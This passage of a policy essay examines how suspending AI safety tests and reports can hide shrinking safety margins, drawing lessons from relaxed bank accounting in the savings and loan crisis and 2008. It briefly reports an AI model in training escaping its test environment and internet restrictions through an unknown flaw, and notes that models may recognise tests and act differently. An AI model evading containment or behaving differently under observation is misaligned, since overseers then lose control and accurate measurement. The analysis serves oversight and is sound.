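Suspending tests or reports is less risky if the model stops changing too. While its tests were on hold, Anthropic paused some of its riskier training on pre-release models for several weeks. OpenAI went further after a model in training got round restrictions on its internet access on 20 September. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

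If a developer stops training on the same day it suspends testing, the last test result still describes the current model. That result may overstate the safety margin, because people can find better ways to use an unchanged model, but the developer isn't adding new abilities that nobody has measured. A company that suspends only the tests has less reason to repair them quickly, since it can keep improving the model in the meantime.

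### Dropping a benchmark

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and later withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, because faulty tasks and leaked answers had made the scores unreliable. This created little opportunity for concealment, because OpenAI published its evidence and anyone with ordinary access to the models can still run both benchmarks. A high coding score is also good publicity, even when it means a safety margin is shrinking.

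Dropping a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons would be more worrying, because few people outside the company could run it with the safeguards off and a high score would be bad publicity. Every benchmark has flaws, so a developer could always find an honest reason to drop an inconvenient one. One way to check its motives is to see whether it applies the same standard to flawed tests that make its models look safe.

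### Delays that the EU code permits

Measure 7.7 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* allows a developer to give the EU's AI Office the full Model Report up to 15 business days after putting a model on the market. This is allowed only if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer provides an interim report without delay.

The interim report must explain why the risks are acceptable and describe any material changes in the wider risk landscape, such as a new kind of model whose reasoning is harder for people to read. The developer can leave the rest, including the random samples from its tests and any available reports by external evaluators, for the full report. The AI Office would have the developer's conclusion on the day of release but might not see the evidence for another three weeks.

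This delay is fairly safe because the developer has to commit to its claims before it provides the evidence. If it claims a margin of 20 points in the interim report, it can't quietly change the figure to 10 when the evidence arrives. The delay also has a fixed end, after which the developer has no innocent explanation for a missing report. But a model can do harm in its first three weeks, and the public may see neither report.

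The code permits another gap that is harder to police. A developer can skip a six-monthly update to a Model Report if it will release a more capable model within a month. This saves work on a model that is about to be replaced. But if the launch slips by four months, the AI Office could be relying on a ten-month-old report. The condition for skipping the update would no longer be met, but the code doesn't set a new deadline for it.

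### What happened at the US testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests AI models before release and used to publish some of its findings. In June 2026, officials told it to stop publishing model assessments while the administration implemented a new executive order, according to sources cited in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* (Hindustan Times). The sources said CAISI was still evaluating models internally and working with other agencies.

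*What Should Be Done*, a June commentary by a former White House staffer, goes further. It mentions reports that CAISI's staff were under a stop-work order for much of the period after Mythos appeared and could not talk to other agencies. The two accounts conflict on whether the centre could work with the rest of government, though they may describe different weeks. There is stronger evidence that officials stopped publication than that they stopped the testing.

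The US centre for AI safety went months without publishing its research. Congress began asking about the halt in August, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that publication had stopped and that the centre had no permanent leader. By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. The administration also finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the administration had not released the text.

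Some publishing has since resumed. On 24 November, NIST, the centre's parent institute, announced *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to measuring how much AI systems increase what people can do. It is open for comment until 22 February. The draft could improve future tests, but it does not assess any model.

When a ban covers every model, the public can't infer anything about a model's safety from the lack of a report. Using the numbers from Dye's example, the public would estimate a margin of 50 for both a model with a margin of 10 and a model with a margin of 90. Officials also told the centre to remove an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. Without it, the public has a harder time knowing which companies' models the centre has tested, and so whose results might be missing.

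Such a ban hurts developers with safe models, because they can't point to a good result from a government tester. OpenAI, for one, told officials it was important to preserve the centre's power. It may have had other reasons, since analysts thought security officials might delay releases if they had more control over testing.

Most of the conditions for concealment applied to the CAISI halt. The centre and the developers knew more than the public, national security was a plausible explanation for the halt, and nobody had announced an end date or promised to publish the missed assessments. But other bodies kept publishing. In September, for example, the British agency AISI released a report from which the American public could learn how GPT-6 Astra, an American model, behaved. We can't tell from the public record whether the missing assessments contained bad news.

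### Clauses that depend on what rivals do

Developers can also relax their requirements through their own safety frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time.

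The clause appears to have remained in force until at least September 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework, which contains the clause, was still the foundation of its approach. On 1 September, OpenAI applied the framework to GPT-6 Astra and linked to the April 2025 announcement. But two weeks earlier, OpenAI had said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the clause may be changed or removed.

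Anthropic takes the opposite approach to OpenAI, which starts with a requirement that it could loosen if a rival is careless. Anthropic's starting requirement is looser, but it could tighten under the company's "competitor-contingent commitments" if rivals are careful. These commitments aim to keep Anthropic in line with its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

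Both clauses depend on knowing what rivals do, so a rival that suspends its safety reports could affect how they apply. OpenAI would find it harder to confirm that the rival's safeguards were weaker, which should keep OpenAI's own requirements in place. Anthropic would find it harder to be confident that the rival's safeguards were strong, so its stricter commitments might never take effect, even if both companies had good safeguards.

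The OpenAI clause could also spread a decline in safety from one company to another. GovAI counts 12 companies with broadly similar safety frameworks. If several of them had a clause like OpenAI's, one careless release could lead a second company to relax its rules, and a third could cite them both. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective would limit its own contribution to the decline. Its promise to acknowledge any change would at least let the public know, although OpenAI would still decide whether it had met the clause's conditions.

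### Good reasons to stop

A developer may have to stop a test because it is dangerous, because it no longer measures what it should, or because the results would help attackers. These problems call for different responses, and none of them justifies stopping all testing and reporting.

| Problem | What to stop | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| The test could harm outsiders | Running it until the environment is secure | Safer tests of the same ability, and reports on what went wrong |
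| The test no longer measures the ability | Using the score as evidence | Work on a replacement, with older tests as a rough guide |
| The results would help attackers | Publishing the details | The test itself, and confidential reports to officials |

The danger can be hard to remove without making the test less useful. If a model has no internet access, testers can't see everything it would do with access. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against risk. Sealing the environment may not be enough, because OpenAI's models escaped theirs by exploiting a previously unknown flaw.

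Hacking tests become more dangerous as models get better at hacking, so a developer may have the strongest reason to stop testing when its safety margin is smallest. If a company stops because its model might break out of the test environment, readers can infer that the company can't rule out that the model is good enough at hacking to escape.

The case for secrecy is strongest for results that could help someone repeat an attack, such as an explanation of how a model got past a particular defence. Reporting that the model's margin has fallen from 20 points to 10 would help an attacker much less, though it may suggest which model to try. CAISI's officials could have withheld the methods and still published a short conclusion about each model.

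### Terms for a safer suspension

A company or agency that suspends a check should give a reason specific enough for others to assess. Anthropic, for example, explained what its models had done, how many test runs it had reviewed and what had gone wrong with the setup. "National security" or "technical problems" would have been too vague to assess. If the full reason is too sensitive to publish, a regulator or outside evaluator could confirm that it justifies the scope of the suspension.

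The suspension also needs a date after which people can reasonably treat silence as bad news. Anthropic could not have known on 23 July how long its repairs would take, and a rigid deadline might have pushed it to restart unsafe tests. But it could have set a review date, such as 31 August, and promised to announce by then either that the test had resumed or a new reason for the delay. One extension would be understandable, but by the fourth, readers would have grounds to suspect problems beyond the test itself.

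While a test is suspended, the developer should use a substitute that measures the same danger. If it can't let a model attack a live network, it could ask the model to find flaws in code on an isolated machine, or search old transcripts for signs of new abilities. The substitute will usually be less informative, so the developer should allow for more error. Suppose the last full test gave a safety margin of 20 points, and recent models have gained about 4 points a month. After a three-month suspension, the developer should report a margin of 8 points at most, and less if the substitute is poor.

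Readers also need the date of the last full test. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* models senders whose information differs only in age. When senders must pay to prove that age, those with fresh information do so and those with sufficiently stale information keep quiet. A developer that repeats "our testing found a low risk" without a date may be relying on a test of an earlier model.

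Confidential reports should continue even when public ones stop. The EU's interim report works this way, and the summaries of internal risk that developers send to California could do the same. A regulator that knows safety margins have fallen can ask for stronger safeguards or a delayed release. This protects the public only if the regulator has the power and independence to act. Critics doubt that CAISI does, now that its staff report informally to the White House.

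Finally, the developer should publish the missed results once it is safe to do so. It could list the affected tests on the first day of the suspension and keep a copy of each model version it would have tested, since testing a newer model later can't replace the missed results. The EU code requires signatories to keep detailed records of their evaluations for at least ten years after a model's release, but it doesn't require them to publish those records.

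The list matters because outsiders can't see how many results a developer has. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* describes a sender with a record of good and bad trading returns, who hides the bad ones by pretending that the record is shorter. A developer could similarly run tests throughout a suspension and publish only the results from after a late improvement, as if testing had just restarted. With a dated list, people would know which results to ask for. The developer with a margin of 30 in Dye's example could still gain 11 points of undeserved confidence, but only until the suspension ended. It would then have to explain why it had kept quiet.

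## What happened when financial reporting rules were relaxed

Banks publish a financial safety margin called capital, and governments have sometimes loosened the rules for measuring it when the figures looked bad. They did this during the US savings and loan crisis of the 1980s and again during the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, with very different results.

### Capital as a safety margin

A bank's capital is the value of what it owns minus what it owes. When its loans lose value, capital absorbs the loss first. Once the capital is gone, the bank is insolvent, and somebody else has to cover any further losses.

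Suppose a savings bank has lent $105 million in mortgages at a fixed 8% and owes its depositors $100 million. Interest rates then rise to 10%. A buyer would pay only about $80 for each $100 of these loans, because $8 a year is 10% of $80. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, uses the same fall in value in an example in *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*.

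| | Book value (the amount lent) | Market value |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | $105 million | $84 million |
| Deposits | $100 million | $100 million |
| Capital | $5 million | −$16 million |

The book value is defensible, since every borrower may still repay in full. But if the bank has to pay depositors 10% to keep their money, it pays out $10 million a year and earns $8.4 million. Losing $1.6 million a year, it will use up its $5 million of book capital in about three years, while the market value shows the problem on the first day.

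### How savings and loans hid their losses

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits and made long-term home loans, mostly at fixed rates. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, thrifts' capital, not counting intangible assets, fell from 5.3% of assets to 0.5% in two years. By the end of 1982, 415 thrifts with $220 billion in assets were insolvent by this measure. A national commission later estimated that closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but the government fund that insured their deposits had only $6.3 billion.

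Many officials thought the insolvencies existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates fell. The Treasury and the White House budget office also wanted solutions that did not immediately add to the federal deficit. The budget counted cash as it was paid out. *Budgetary Treatment of Deposit Insurance*, a 1991 report, explains that such systems are slow to recognise losses that take years to be paid. Closing a thrift therefore looked more expensive than leaving it open, which appeared to cost nothing.

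The thrifts' regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, began by lowering its minimum capital requirement from 5% of insured deposits to 4% in November 1980 and 3% in January 1982. It also let thrifts calculate the minimum from their average deposits over five years instead of their current deposits. A thrift that had $100 million in deposits for four years and then grew to $500 million had an average of $180 million, so it needed only $5.4 million of capital, or about 1.1% of its current deposits. New thrifts had even lower requirements, and a founder with $2 million could build $1.3 billion in assets within a year.

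The board also changed how thrifts calculated capital. A thrift that sold a loan at a loss because interest rates had risen could spread the loss over ten years and list the remaining loss as an asset. If it sold a $100,000 loan for $80,000, it could record a loss of $2,000 in the first year and list the other $18,000 as an asset. From late 1982, thrifts could also count increases in the market value of their buildings toward capital, although they did not have to subtract falls in the market value of their mortgages.

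The most far-reaching change concerned takeovers. Suppose a healthy thrift acquired a failed one that owed a depositor $100,000 and held a $100,000 mortgage now worth only $80,000. The buyer recorded the $20,000 gap as an asset called goodwill, which it gradually wrote off as an expense. Because it expected the borrower to repay the mortgage in full, it also gradually recorded $20,000 as income. Before the change, it spread both amounts over about ten years, so they cancelled out. From July 1982, it could spread the goodwill over up to 40 years. In equal instalments over 40 years, the expense was only $500 a year against $2,000 of income, which produced an apparent profit of $1,500 a year for ten years, followed by a loss of $500 a year for 30 years.

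Goodwill rose from $7.9 billion in June 1982 to $22 billion at the end of 1983, when it made up 67% of the industry's capital under the regulator's rules. Because the regulator based enforcement on this capital figure, its own rules made it hard for it to act. At the end of 1984, the two measures of capital differed widely.

| Measure | Insolvent thrifts | Their assets |
|---|---|---|
| Tangible capital | 695 | $360.2 billion |
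| Regulatory accounting | 71 | $14.8 billion |

### What the delay cost

The optimists were partly right, because interest rates fell sharply in 1983 and many traditional thrifts became profitable again. But thrifts that were insolvent on the tangible measure still held 35% of the industry's assets. Their owners had little left to lose, so they were drawn to risky loans, where they would keep any profit and the insurance fund would take most of any loss. Insured depositors had little reason to check what a thrift did with their money.

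New lending powers let these owners make many risky loans, and the accounting rules made such loans look profitable from the start. A developer might borrow $1 million for two years at 12%, with a 4% fee. The thrift would lend $1.28 million and pay itself the $240,000 of interest and the $40,000 fee from the loan, so it could report income before the developer had paid anything. At the fastest-growing thrifts, loan fees accounted for almost all net income in 1983 and 1984, and each new loan helped to hide problems with the older ones.

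*The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* (Curry and Shibut, 2000) puts the final cost of thrift failures between 1986 and 1995 at $152.9 billion. Taxpayers paid $123.8 billion and the thrift industry paid the rest. The FDIC's history gives a total of just over $160 billion, based on an earlier official estimate.

The difference between $25 billion and $153 billion reflects more than delay, because the later figure includes thrifts that were still solvent in 1983 and losses from a property slump that would have hurt lenders anyway. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses spending for Congress, tried to isolate the effect of delay. According to American Banker's *Eased Regulations Doubled Cost Of the Thrift Bailout, Study Says*, it estimated that failing to close thrifts as soon as they became insolvent accounted for $66 billion of a $127 billion bill. A critic called the research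 fundamentally flawed, and the CBO defended it in a letter published in American Banker, *Budget Office took pains in estimating bailout*. Woodward (1993), then chief economist for the Republican staff of the House Budget Committee, agreed that leaving thrifts open had raised the cost, and noted that most troubled thrifts never recovered.

The loose accounting also left the government unsure how large the problem was. Curry and Shibut report that in the year before the main clean-up began in August 1989, most forecasts of its cost were between $30 billion and $50 billion. By June 1991, the official range was $100 billion to $160 billion. The direct cost turned out to be $82.7 billion. Forecasters had relied on thrifts' own statements, which were often out of date and showed much smaller losses than examiners later found. CBO avoided reported book values in its own estimates, because regulators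 had closed some thrifts that looked highly capitalised and left open others that were insolvent even on their books.

Giving weak institutions more time did not always end this badly. The FDIC had a similar problem with mutual savings banks and also let some of them operate with too little capital. But it restricted their growth, made less use of accounting devices and had the money to close the weakest banks. Some of the banks it left open failed later, but they cost a small fraction of what the thrifts did.

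### What changed in 2008 and 2009

By 2008, American banks reported many of their assets at fair value. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets US accounting standards, defined this in Statement 157 as the price a company would receive for an asset in an orderly sale on the reporting date. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2009), the standard ranks the evidence for that price. Current prices for identical assets in an active market come first, then evidence such as prices for similar assets, and finally the company's own assumptions where no market evidence exists. In the strictest form, "mark-to-market" accounting, changes in the price go straight into reported profit or loss.

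When the market for mortgage-backed securities froze, banks argued that the few remaining sales were at panic prices, and that valuing their holdings at those prices forced them to report losses they might never suffer. Some wanted the government to suspend the rule that required this. No US authority did, although the sequence of events can give the opposite impression.

| Date | Action | Effect on fair value |
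|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2008 | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and FASB clarify how to value assets in disorderly markets | Guidance only |
| 3 October 2008 | Congress restates the SEC's power to suspend Statement 157 | None, since the SEC did not use the power |
| 10 October 2008 | FASB issues further guidance on inactive markets | Guidance only |
| 13 October 2008 | The International Accounting Standards Board lets companies reclassify some assets | Main accounts stop following market prices for those assets |
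| 2 April 2009 | FASB adopts new guidance on inactive markets and on lasting falls in value | Method modified, objective kept |

*Authority to suspend mark-to-market accounting* (US Code, 2018), which reproduces the October 2008 provision, lets the SEC suspend Statement 157 for any company or type of transaction if this serves the public interest and is consistent with protecting investors. It leaves the SEC's existing powers intact, and the Journal of Accountancy described it as reaffirming a power the SEC already had.

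Even suspending Statement 157 would have done less than many people expected, because it defined fair value but other standards required companies to use it. According to Gibson Dunn's summary of the SEC staff's study, companies would still have had to report fair values without Statement 157, but their methods would have been less consistent and they would have made fewer disclosures.

Congress had ordered that study in the same act. In December 2008 the staff delivered a 211-page report that advised against suspending fair value accounting and recommended better guidance for inactive markets instead (SEC, *Congressionally-Mandated Study Says Improve, Do Not Suspend, Fair Value Accounting Standards*, 2008). The institutions in the sample held 45% of their assets at fair value, and changes in value affected income for only 25% of assets. Fair value did not appear to play a meaningful role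 in that year's US bank failures, which the staff attributed to growing credit losses, doubts about asset quality and, in some cases, a loss of confidence among lenders and investors.

The international change went further than anything in the United States. The International Accounting Standards Board, whose rules apply in the European Union and many other places, allowed banks to move certain assets out of the categories they reported at fair value. Banks could backdate the move to 1 July, before the worst of that autumn's price falls. Falls in the value of the moved assets then reduced reported profit only if the bank judged the assets to be impaired. Banks still had to disclose the assets' current fair value in the notes to their accounts, so a careful reader could work out what the headline figures left out.

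FASB issued new mark-to-market guidance in April 2009 under heavy pressure from Congress. At a hearing on 12 March, members of a House subcommittee asked for new guidance within three weeks. FASB published proposals on 17 March, took comments until 1 April and voted the next day. Hamilton (2009), in *FASB Adopts Mark-to-Market Guidance in Reaction to Congress' Desire*, notes that the objective of a valuation was still to find the price in an orderly sale under current conditions. The guidance added factors for deciding whether a market had become much less active. If a bond had last sold for $60 in a forced sale and a bank's model valued it at $85, the bank now had clearer grounds for giving the $60 less weight. Mondaq (2009) reports that the guidance could not be applied to reporting periods ending before 15 March 2009, so the bank could not use it to rewrite its 2008 results.

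The same day's decision on lasting falls in value changed where banks reported some losses. If a bank did not expect to sell a bond before its price recovered, only the loss from expected missed payments reduced its profit. The bank reported the rest in a separate part of its accounts, where investors could still see it.

### When market prices can mislead

Banks had a serious argument for relief, because a bank that sells assets to repair its capital can push down prices for everyone else. Suppose two banks each hold $100 of the same bonds and owe $94, and a regulator requires capital of at least 5% of assets. An insurer in trouble sells similar bonds, and the price falls by 3%. Each bank now has $97 of bonds and $3 of capital, or 3.1%. At that price, each must sell $37 of bonds and use the money to repay debt, leaving $60 of assets, to get back to 5%. Because both banks are selling at once,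 the price will fall further and they will have to sell even more. If the bonds would eventually have paid in full, the banks take losses they could have avoided by holding them.

*Mark-to-market accounting and liquidity pricing* (Allen and Carletti, 2008) models a crisis in which asset prices reflect how much cash buyers have and may bear little relation to what the assets will earn. In the model, trouble among insurers pushes the market value of banks' assets below what the banks owe, so mark-to-market accounting makes them insolvent. Under historical cost accounting, which records assets at the price the bank paid, the same banks stay open and repay everyone.

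Plantin, Sapra and Shin reached a more mixed result in *Marking-to-Market: Panacea or Pandora's Box?* (2008). In their model, historical-cost accounting also causes bad decisions, since managers may sell good assets just to report a gain. Market-price accounting causes harm when managers sell because they expect others to sell first. This harm is greatest for assets that are long-lived, hard to sell and first in line for repayment, as most bank loans are.

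These models show how fair value accounting could spread losses, but not how much it did so in 2008. The SEC staff's findings suggest it was not a main cause of that year's bank failures. Banks also appear to have had plenty of freedom to avoid valuing assets at low market prices. *Bank valuation and accounting discretion during a financial crisis* (Huizinga and Laeven, 2012) compared US banks' reported asset values with the values implied by their share prices. Banks overstated the value of property-related assets, especially during the mortgage crisis. Those with large holdings of mortgage-backed securities set aside less for bad loans, and distressed banks classified such securities in ways that made their accounts look better.

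Huizinga and Laeven also found that the share prices of banks with many of these securities rose when standard-setters relaxed the rules. The new figures may have misled investors, or investors may have expected regulators to force fewer sales, which would have helped the banks even if everyone knew the securities' true values.

### Relaxing the consequence while publishing the figure

In the two-bank example, the damage comes from the rule that a bank below 5% must sell. A regulator could publish the 3.1% and give the bank a year to raise more capital. That would remove the pressure to sell without overstating the bank's strength. Letting the bank report 6%, as if the price had never fallen, would also remove the pressure, but depositors, lenders and eventually the regulator would lose the warning.

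US supervisors used the first approach in the stress tests of 2009. They estimated how much each of the 19 largest bank holding companies would lose in a recession worse than most forecasters expected, and how much capital it would have left. On 7 May they published the results for each bank. Ten of the 19 needed more capital, about $75 billion in total, of which Bank of America needed $33.9 billion. The banks had six months to raise it, and the Treasury would provide capital to any that could not raise enough privately.

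Publishing a shortfall is much safer when someone can fill it. If the thrifts' regulator had announced in 1982 that 415 institutions were insolvent, while its fund held a quarter of the money needed, it might have started a run on all of them. In 2009, investors who saw a bad result could also see where the missing capital would come from. The nine banks that needed no more capital also benefited, because investors no longer had to suspect every bank equally. The public had to suspect every AI model equally when CAISI stopped publishing all its model assessments.

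Thrift regulators lowered the minimum capital requirement from 5% to 3% and let thrifts count goodwill and defer losses when calculating their capital. Anyone could see the lower minimum, but the accounting changes did more damage to the public record because they let a thrift with no tangible capital report that it met the requirement. Some stricter figures were still available, including those in *Thrift Industry* (1986) by GAO, Congress's audit office, which showed that the number of insolvent thrifts had grown steadily from 1982 to 1985. But regulators enforced their rules using the more flattering figure, so the stricter one had little effect.

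Publishing an accurate figure is also not enough if the institution can keep taking risks. The FDIC limited the growth of the savings banks it gave more time, while thrifts with no capital left could double in size. If AI safety margins can be measured well enough, a regulator could similarly give a developer three months to restore a margin that had fallen from 20 points to 10, provided that the developer published the lower figure and did not make the model more capable in the meantime.

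## How financial measures differ from capability measures

In 2009, supervisors told Bank of America that it was $33.9 billion short of capital. The bank therefore knew exactly how much to raise, and each dollar counted the same whichever investor it came from. A developer that is ten points short of its intended safety margin has no interchangeable unit like the dollar for making up the difference.

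Anthropic now reports both kinds of measure in the prospectus for its first public share sale, which it amended on 2 November 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the amendment put third-quarter revenue at $16.956 billion. In the same filing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI dramatically accelerating AI progress. Investors have far more ways to check Anthropic's revenue than to check whether it has met the threshold. However, its 2026 accounts are interim and unaudited, so this year's revenue figures are less firm than its annual ones.

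### Seven properties compared

| Property | Financial measure | Capability measure |
|---|---|---|
| Common unit | Anthropic and OpenAI both report revenue in dollars | CoBench gives a percentage, and METR's time horizon is in hours |
| Adding up | Three quarters of revenue make nine months of revenue | A biology score plus a hacking score means nothing |
| Agreed standard | US accounting rules define when a sale counts as revenue | METR's three ways of counting cheating gave one model horizons from 11.3 to over 270 hours |
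| Independent records | A bank confirms a balance directly to the auditor | The developer often holds the only test logs |
| Repeatability | Two clerks adding up the same invoices should get the same total | Two runs of one model can differ by chance, and two harnesses can differ by far more |
| Materiality | An auditor sets an amount below which errors don't matter | One overlooked ability can matter more than many wrong scores |
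| Shelf life | Accounts stay usable for months | A finding can become misleading within days or weeks |

Revenue figures add up, so readers can check them against one another for errors. Anthropic had revenue of $16,286 million in the first half of 2026 and $16,956 million in the third quarter, which together match the $33.24 billion for nine months given in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Capability scores can't be checked this way because they don't add up. If two models each solve 60 of 100 hacking tasks, an attacker who uses both might solve anywhere from 60, if the models fail on the same tasks, to 100, if they have no failures in common.

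A company can't easily invent a bank balance, because the auditor can write to the bank. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent to the bank's records may be a cloud provider's bill. Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud, so Google could tell an auditor how much computing Anthropic had used. The auditor could then compare this with the training runs Anthropic had declared. The bill might not show whether the computers were training a model or serving customers. Google is also less neutral than a bank, since its stake in Anthropic was worth more than $100 billion at the offer price.

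An accounting error is material if it could change a reasonable investor's decision. Auditors often start from a rule of thumb, such as 5% of profit or 1% of revenue, and adjust it. For Anthropic's third quarter, 5% of the $567 million operating loss is about $28 million, while 1% of revenue is about $170 million, roughly six times as much. On a capability test, the importance of an error depends on how close the model's score is to a threshold. A three-point error is trivial if the model scores 40 points below the threshold, but if it scores two points below, the same error could hide the fact that the model has crossed it.

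Accounts and test results also go out of date in different ways. Under US rules, Anthropic's accounts to 30 June would generally have become too old on 13 November to use in its share sale, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. They would still have correctly described the six months they covered. But a capability score can become wrong even for the model that testers measured, because somebody finds a better way to use the model.

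### Why more testing mostly moves a score upwards

Testers can show that a model has an ability by getting it to succeed at a task. If it fails, they may not have found the right method. The best genuine score so far is a lower bound on the most the model could score under any method, and more testing can raise that score but not lower it.

If testers try three methods on a model and get scores of 48, 55 and 62, they should report 62. An appraiser with three estimates of a building's value might sensibly average them, but the testers' average, 55, would depend on how many poor methods they had tried. A fourth method that scored 58 would leave the best score at 62, while one that scored 71 would raise the estimate of what the model can do by nine points.

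This reasoning works only if the successes are genuine. Leaked answers, cheating and luck can all push a score above C. If testers try ten equally good methods, and each score has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of three points, the highest score will be about 4.6 points too high on average. Testers should therefore rerun the best method on fresh tasks before relying on the result.

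Financial auditors have a similar problem with debts. They can confirm the loans on a company's books, but any hidden loans would raise the total. Auditors therefore check payments made after the end of the year for bills the company left out. They also get some help from lenders, who will eventually ask for their money back, whereas nobody has a comparable reason to report a model's hidden ability.

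A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Managers respond to measurement too, for instance by persuading customers to order early so that this year's sales look better. But an auditor can count the cash in a company's safe without warning, and this works because counting the cash doesn't change the amount. A surprise test of a model may fail, because the model can work out from the task itself that it is being tested.

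### Judgement in financial figures

Financial measures, like capability measures, depend partly on judgment. A bank that lends $10 billion, for example, has to estimate how much it will lose. If it expects 2% of the loans to default and expects to lose 40% of the money in those loans, it sets aside $10 billion × 0.02 × 0.4 = $80 million. If it expects 3% to default, it sets aside $120 million. Anthropic's formula for misalignment risk has much the same form.

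A bank has thousands of loans and finds out within a few years how many default, so an auditor can compare the bank's earlier forecasts with the results. No AI developer has a record of AI catastrophes to compare with its risk ratings, although it could keep such a record for smaller events, such as filter failures.

When a company's shares have no market price, a rise in its estimated value can appear as a loss in its own accounts and a gain in an investor's. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash* reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 but an operating loss of only $693 million. Most of the difference was a $72.4 billion charge on notes and similar instruments that could convert into shares. The Indian Express explains that as Anthropic's valuation rose, so did the estimated value of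 what it owed these investors, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes a passage from Amazon's accounts that records an increase of about $50.5 billion in the value of its existing Anthropic stock in the second quarter.

Investors can eventually check estimates of a company's value against a market price, but safety margins have no such price. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they opened on 19 November at $111.50. Analysts still disagreed, with one putting fair value at $92 a share and another setting a two-year target of $155, but from that day anyone could compare an estimate with what buyers were paying.

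Even audited accounts can confuse readers. OpenAI's 2025 accounts leaked to the Financial Times in June 2026. They show revenue of $13.07 billion, an operating loss of about $20.92 billion and a net loss of $38.53 billion, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Financials Leaked*, which also reports a non-cash charge of $41.55 billion for revaluing investors' interests. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Financials Leaked Ahead Of IPO?* puts that charge at roughly $30 billion. Adding either charge to the operating loss gives more than the reported net loss, so the accounts must contain other items that reduce the loss, by about $24 billion if the first figure is right or $12 billion if the second is. A reader with the full accounts could find those items and see which report was right, whereas nobody could reconcile two verbal risk ratings this way.

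Companies also publish figures that accounting rules don't define. Anthropic calculates its run-rate revenue by multiplying usage fees from the past 28 days by 13 and adding monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12. With usage fees of $2 billion and subscriptions of $500 million, the result would be $32 billion. Anthropic would earn that much only if its recent sales continued for a year, so the figure is partly a forecast. Anthropic has published this formula, but it hasn't published one for the word "low".

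### Legal thresholds for compute, revenue and damage

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois combine financial measures with a technical one. According to Mondaq, all three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, which train such a model and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The laws define catastrophic risk partly by the scale of harm, with thresholds of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

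Alder and Birch are two invented developers. Alder has trained a very large model but has hardly any customers. Birch sells a popular product based on a smaller model.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3 × 10²⁶ operations | 6 × 10²⁵ operations |
| Revenue last year | $40 million | $4 billion |
| Frontier developer under the state laws | Yes | No |
| Large frontier developer | No | No |
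| Above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations | Yes | Yes |

Alder has to publish basic facts about its model and report serious incidents, but not a safety framework or a summary of its risk assessments. Birch has none of these duties, despite having 100 times the revenue. If better training data made Birch's model better than Alder's at helping people make pathogens, the state laws would still not cover it. The EU's AI Act would presume that both models pose systemic risk, although a developer can contest this.

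The revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of compliance, which is a reasonable aim, but a company's revenue can lag far behind its technology. Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024 and $4,585 million in 2025. If the state laws had applied in 2025, Anthropic's 2024 revenue would have kept it from counting as a large developer in the year it released Claude Opus 4.

The damage threshold also shows how hard it is to put different harms on one scale. A foreseeable incident that would kill 40 people and destroy $900 million of property falls below both the casualty limit and the dollar limit. One that would destroy $1.1 billion of property and hurt nobody exceeds the dollar limit, though many people would consider it less serious. Legislators would have had to assign a dollar value to a life to add the two kinds of harm together.

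Compute is only a stand-in for capability. Developers often estimate it with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the small pieces of text a model learns from. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the state threshold. A company can calculate this figure before training starts, without arguing about elicitation or scoring rules.

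Training compute can become a less reliable guide to capability over time. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, an ability that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in two years, well below a threshold of 10²⁶. A developer can also train a small model on a larger model's answers, or improve a finished model by giving it better tools and more time to reason. Meanwhile, analysts expect the number of models above 10²⁶ operations to grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The threshold could therefore cover many ordinary models while missing some dangerous ones.

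Anthropic's recent progress is an example of capability growing for reasons other than compute. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that METR ruled out greater computing power as the reason.

### Why money can't stand in for safety

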